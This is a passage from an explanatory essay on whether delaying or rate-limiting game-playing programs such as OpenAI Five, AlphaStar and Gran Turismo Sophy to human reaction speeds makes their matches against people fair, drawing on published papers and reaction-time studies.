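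The choice of positions also affects how much search a study finds. Campitelli and Gobet later gave players complex problems and found that stronger players searched deeper and faster. Strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as earlier studies had reported, so a test with simpler positions could easily underestimate how much they can calculate.

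## Does slowing a machine to human speed make a contest fair?

Slowing a game-playing program to human speed removes one of its advantages over people, but it doesn't make the contest fair, because people also misclick, lose track of things and see only part of the game at a time. There is also no single human speed to copy. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes about 250 milliseconds, but the players in Capture the Flag took an average of 559 milliseconds to make their first attempt to tag an opponent.

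### Which human reaction time?

A simple reaction time is the shortest time in which someone can respond to a signal they are waiting for. The figure varies between studies. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) says that Francis Galton reported times below 190 milliseconds for young people in the 19th century. *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* cites later studies with figures from 231 to 397 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues attribute some of the variation to delays in laboratory computers. An experimenter who slows an agent to match a laboratory figure may therefore be including equipment delay as well as human reaction time.

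The human average of 559 milliseconds in Capture the Flag includes turning and aiming as well as noticing the opponent. Delaying the agent's observations by that much would make it slower than people, because it also needs time to turn and aim. The agent averaged 258 milliseconds on the same measure, so the delay needed to match human speed is closer to 301 milliseconds.

A machine slowed to a human's average reaction time is still more consistent than the human. Suppose a player's reaction times follow a bell curve with an average of 250 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 40. The player will take more than 300 milliseconds about one time in ten, while a program with a fixed delay of 250 never will. If the delay is instead set to 190 milliseconds, a time the player can reach on a good attempt, the player will be faster than the program only about one time in 15.

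### OpenAI Five's built-in delay

OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, had a delay close to the laboratory figure. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the program observed and acted only on every fourth frame. The game also kept running while the network computed, so each action took effect four frames after the observation it was based on (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

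An unexpected event could happen one to four frames before the program next looked. The program then spent four frames computing, so its reaction time was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. The average is 217 milliseconds if all four values are equally likely. Berner and colleagues compare this with 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, though they think people probably react more slowly than that in a Dota game.

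The researchers chose this timing partly to save computing power and partly to bring the program's reactions closer to a person's. They trained OpenAI Five with the delay and report no comparison with a faster or slower version. OpenAI Five's victory shows that a program with these reactions can beat world champions, but not how much strength it would lose with a delay of 400 milliseconds.

The delay also left the program with its other advantages. At every step, it received about 16,000 values describing everything its team could see, whereas a person has to click around to find the same information. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes and received almost identical information. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that the heroes interrupted spells and combined their powers in ways that seemed impossible for people, despite a reaction time of about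 200 milliseconds. A human team has to watch for the right moment and agree on what to do, which a test of simple reactions doesn't measure.

### AlphaStar's bursts of speed

The dispute over AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was mainly about the number and precision of its actions. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar acted less often than they did, but many players thought it had won through superhuman control of its units.

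Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recorded games for the research group AI Impacts. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and over their busiest five seconds it reached a rate of 495 a minute to MaNa's 615. By both measures, AlphaStar looks slower than its human opponent.

MaNa reached his peak speed early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving orders. AlphaStar reached its peak speed in battle, when it gave about 41 commands in five seconds, including commands to move threatened units, attack weak targets and lift enemy units off the ground.

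To find out how fast people fight, Korzekwa looked at another 15 games between professionals. Their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute. Some were higher, but these often included repeated clicks or orders to build new units, and he couldn't confidently say that anyone had exceeded 450 without such actions. In combat against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, and it never beat him without reaching nearly 500.

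Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he considers this harder to establish than many critics did. He had to judge which moments counted as combat, and his software's timing of events was sometimes off by a few seconds. His evidence makes it very likely that AlphaStar was faster than a person in battle. But he couldn't replay the matches with a slower copy, so he couldn't test whether it would have lost without that speed.

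AlphaStar lost a rematch against MaNa in January 2019, but the loss could have been due to its restricted view, its shorter training or MaNa's tactics. In the earlier games, AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except areas out of sight of its own units and buildings. For the rematch, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. That version had only half as much training as the agents that had beaten MaNa. MaNa also found a way to make it mismanage its army over and over, which may have worked against the earlier agents too.

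### Were AlphaStar's later limits strict enough?

For its next tests against people, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) write that there is no universally accepted idea of fairness in such matches. They set the conditions with advice from professional players and the game's publisher. TLO, who had joined the project and is an author of the paper, said the new version felt "very fair".

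The limit works out to 264 actions a minute, but the game counts actions differently and sometimes recorded more than 500 a minute for AlphaStar under this limit. The game also keeps a separate count of effective actions, meant to exclude commands that achieve nothing. The table gives the averages per minute from AlphaStar's online matches as each of StarCraft's three races, or sides.

| Race | AlphaStar, all actions | People, all actions | AlphaStar, effective | People, effective |
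|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

AlphaStar averaged fewer actions than people but a slightly higher number of effective actions, so whether it was faster on average depends on which count is used. People had much higher peaks on both counts. Even the count of effective actions is unreliable, since it reached 4,166 a minute for one person, or 69 a second, which is faster than anyone can make decisions. The player was likely holding down a key, which repeats a command many times, as Korzekwa suggests for other bursts.

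With these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. To see how much the action limit mattered, Vinyals and colleagues varied it in a smaller experiment on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. They scored the agents on a scale where a bot that never acts gets zero.

| Limit, compared with the normal one | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 1,392 |
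| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, but cutting it to a tenth lowered performance by 395 points. Surprisingly, agents with a looser limit were weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents spent their training perfecting small-scale control of units instead of learning varied strategies. The researchers must have trained a separate agent under each limit, because this explanation wouldn't make sense otherwise.

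A looser limit can't make the best possible play worse, because an agent can leave the extra actions unused. The drop of 129 points at twice the normal limit must therefore come from training. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so luck in the games can't explain the drop, though another training run might give a different result.

The same paper includes what appears to be a frozen test. Vinyals and colleagues took an earlier agent that had only learned to imitate people, and had it play against itself under various action limits. The normal limit didn't affect its win rate. But an agent that copies people will seldom try to act much faster than they do, so the limit had few actions to block. They report no such test of the final agent, or of the one that beat MaNa.

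In online matches, the final AlphaStar played with one handicap it hadn't trained with, a delay of about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. It would therefore take at least 185 milliseconds on average to see an event that happened at a random moment, and at least 295 to respond. That average seems comparable to a human's, though AlphaStar could choose to look more often during a battle, when speed matters most.

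### A racing program with slower reactions

Sony AI tested human-length delays on Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), the program chose steering and acceleration ten times a second. The researchers tried rates from 5 to 60 and found no substantial benefit above ten.

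Acting ten times a second doesn't make a program's reactions slow. A referee made this point in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, and asked how well Sophy would drive with a delay of 250 milliseconds. Another referee, J. Christian Gerdes, put the reaction time of even fast people at around 300 milliseconds. Sophy responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while the researchers' figure for professional athletes was 200 to 250.

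Wurman and colleagues then trained versions of Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three achieved a superhuman lap time. This shows that very fast reactions aren't necessary to beat the best human lap times. But these agents had learned to drive with the delay, so the result doesn't show how a frozen Sophy would perform if a delay were added. An agent could also lose much of its lead over humans and still achieve a superhuman lap time.

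Driving alone is also an easy case for a delayed agent. At 300 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 21 metres in 250 milliseconds, but the track doesn't change and Sophy receives a description of roughly the next six seconds of it. Other drivers are harder to predict. Wurman and colleagues mention that a person may brake slightly earlier than Sophy would before a difficult corner, so Sophy has to avoid hitting the car from behind. A delay would probably do more harm in traffic than on an empty track.

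The version of Sophy that raced against people had no added delay. In their reply to the referees, the researchers said they didn't know how to measure precisely how much reaction time mattered. They argued that people's smoother control, at up to 60 inputs a second, made up for Sophy's faster reactions. Their own tests make this doubtful, since Sophy gained little from acting more than ten times a second.

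The races do provide evidence that fast reactions weren't enough to win. In July 2021, Sophy beat three top drivers' lap times, but a team of four Sophys lost to four human drivers, 86 points to 70. After the researchers improved its training and enlarged its network, Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52. Faster reactions probably don't explain the improvement, because Sophy's were already far faster than a person's in July. But the October team might still have lost if its reactions had been delayed by 250 milliseconds.

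### Slowing people down instead

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by adding network or display delay while people play. In *Latency and Player Actions in Online Games* (2006), Mark Claypool and Kajal Claypool put the tolerable delay at about 100 milliseconds for first-person games such as shooters, 500 milliseconds for games in which the player watches a character from outside, and 1,000 milliseconds for games viewed from above, such as real-time strategy.

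These delays come on top of the player's own reaction time. Someone who already needs half a second to find and shoot an opponent can still do worse with another tenth of a second of delay, so small errors in setting a machine's delay may matter in a shooter. The higher threshold for strategy games suggests that AlphaStar's delay of 110 milliseconds was a mild handicap for most of the game, though perhaps not in a close battle.

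A player who plays one session with an added delay resembles a frozen agent, because they formed their habits without the delay. With weeks of practice they might learn to aim further ahead of a moving target. The thresholds therefore don't show how well people could play after adapting.

### How far should the handicap go?

One view is that a machine should have every limit that affects a human player. Peter Stone, now Sony AI's chief scientist, and his colleagues wanted football between robots and people to preserve "the essence of the game". Canaan and colleagues describe two of the resulting rules: robots shouldn't run much faster than people and should communicate only through sounds people can hear. Such rules make it harder to argue that a winning robot was playing a different game.

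Human limits are hard to measure and depend on each other. A StarCraft player's clicking speed depends on what is happening in the battle, so we can't infer how fast someone can rescue damaged units from how fast they tap a key. Making a machine use the same tools as people also creates problems. Canaan and colleagues point out that requiring a robot arm and a physical controller would turn a study of game playing into a robotics project.

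Another approach is to make the machine slightly slower than people. The experimenter then doesn't need an exact figure for human speed, and if the machine still wins, it must have some other advantage. According to Korzekwa, some StarCraft players won't be impressed until a program wins with fewer actions per minute than a person. He suggests 215 actions per minute as a reasonable limit for AlphaStar, which is the lowest peak rate during combat that he found for a winning professional.

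There is good evidence that agents can still play well when slowed to human speed. In AlphaStar's training experiment, agents limited to 11 actions per five seconds, or 132 a minute, showed no real loss in performance, although they faced only other agents. Sophy reached superhuman lap times with a delay of 250 milliseconds, and Capture the Flag agents trained with a lag of 267 milliseconds still usually beat strong human players.

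But an agent slowed to human speed may still win through better control rather than better planning. AlphaStar never slips with a mouse, and it can select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. Even when limited to a camera view, it could target places outside the view more accurately than people, though it was less accurate within the view. Limiting the number of actions removes none of these advantages, and it may make precision more valuable because each action matters more.

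The camera also affected how often agents won. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents by imitation and tested them against StarCraft's built-in "elite" bot, which they beat 87% of the time with the camera and 96% without it. The difference is about 222 Elo points, more than the 121 that agents lost when their action limit was cut to a quarter. The two experiments used different agents and opponents, so the comparison is rough, but an unrestricted view could matter as much as a large difference in speed.

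Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest is impossible. They list seven ways a match can be unfair, and the table illustrates them, mostly with the programs discussed here.

| Kind of fairness | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Input | OpenAI Five receives everything its team can see at once |
| Output | AlphaStar gives orders without a mouse or keyboard |
| Experience | Sophy practised for more than 45,000 driving hours |
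| Knowledge | AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded human games |
| Computing power | AlphaStar's agents each trained on 32 specialised processors for 44 days |
| Psychology | People abandoned 3,140 of the public games they lost to OpenAI Five, which never gives up |
| Common sense | People know without training that coins are probably good and fire is probably bad |

Not all of these differences favour the machine, and they can't cancel out because they have no common unit. People also give a human player credit for skill when that player knows more openings or stays calmer, but may see the same advantage in a machine as unfair. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only an artificial system essentially equivalent to a person, with a lifetime of human experience, could compete on completely equal terms.

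This is a convincing objection to treating a victory as proof of human-level intelligence. It matters less for testing whether AlphaStar needed its bursts of speed, because that requires only comparing AlphaStar with and without them.

Gerdes proposed another way to separate speed from tactics in his review of the Sophy paper. Sophy was so fast on two of the three tracks that it could win by getting in front and staying there, which made its skill at overtaking hard to judge. He suggested racing earlier versions of Sophy whose lap times matched the human drivers'. If one of them won, faster laps couldn't explain the win. But those versions would have had less practice at overtaking, so a loss might be weak evidence about the finished program's tactics.
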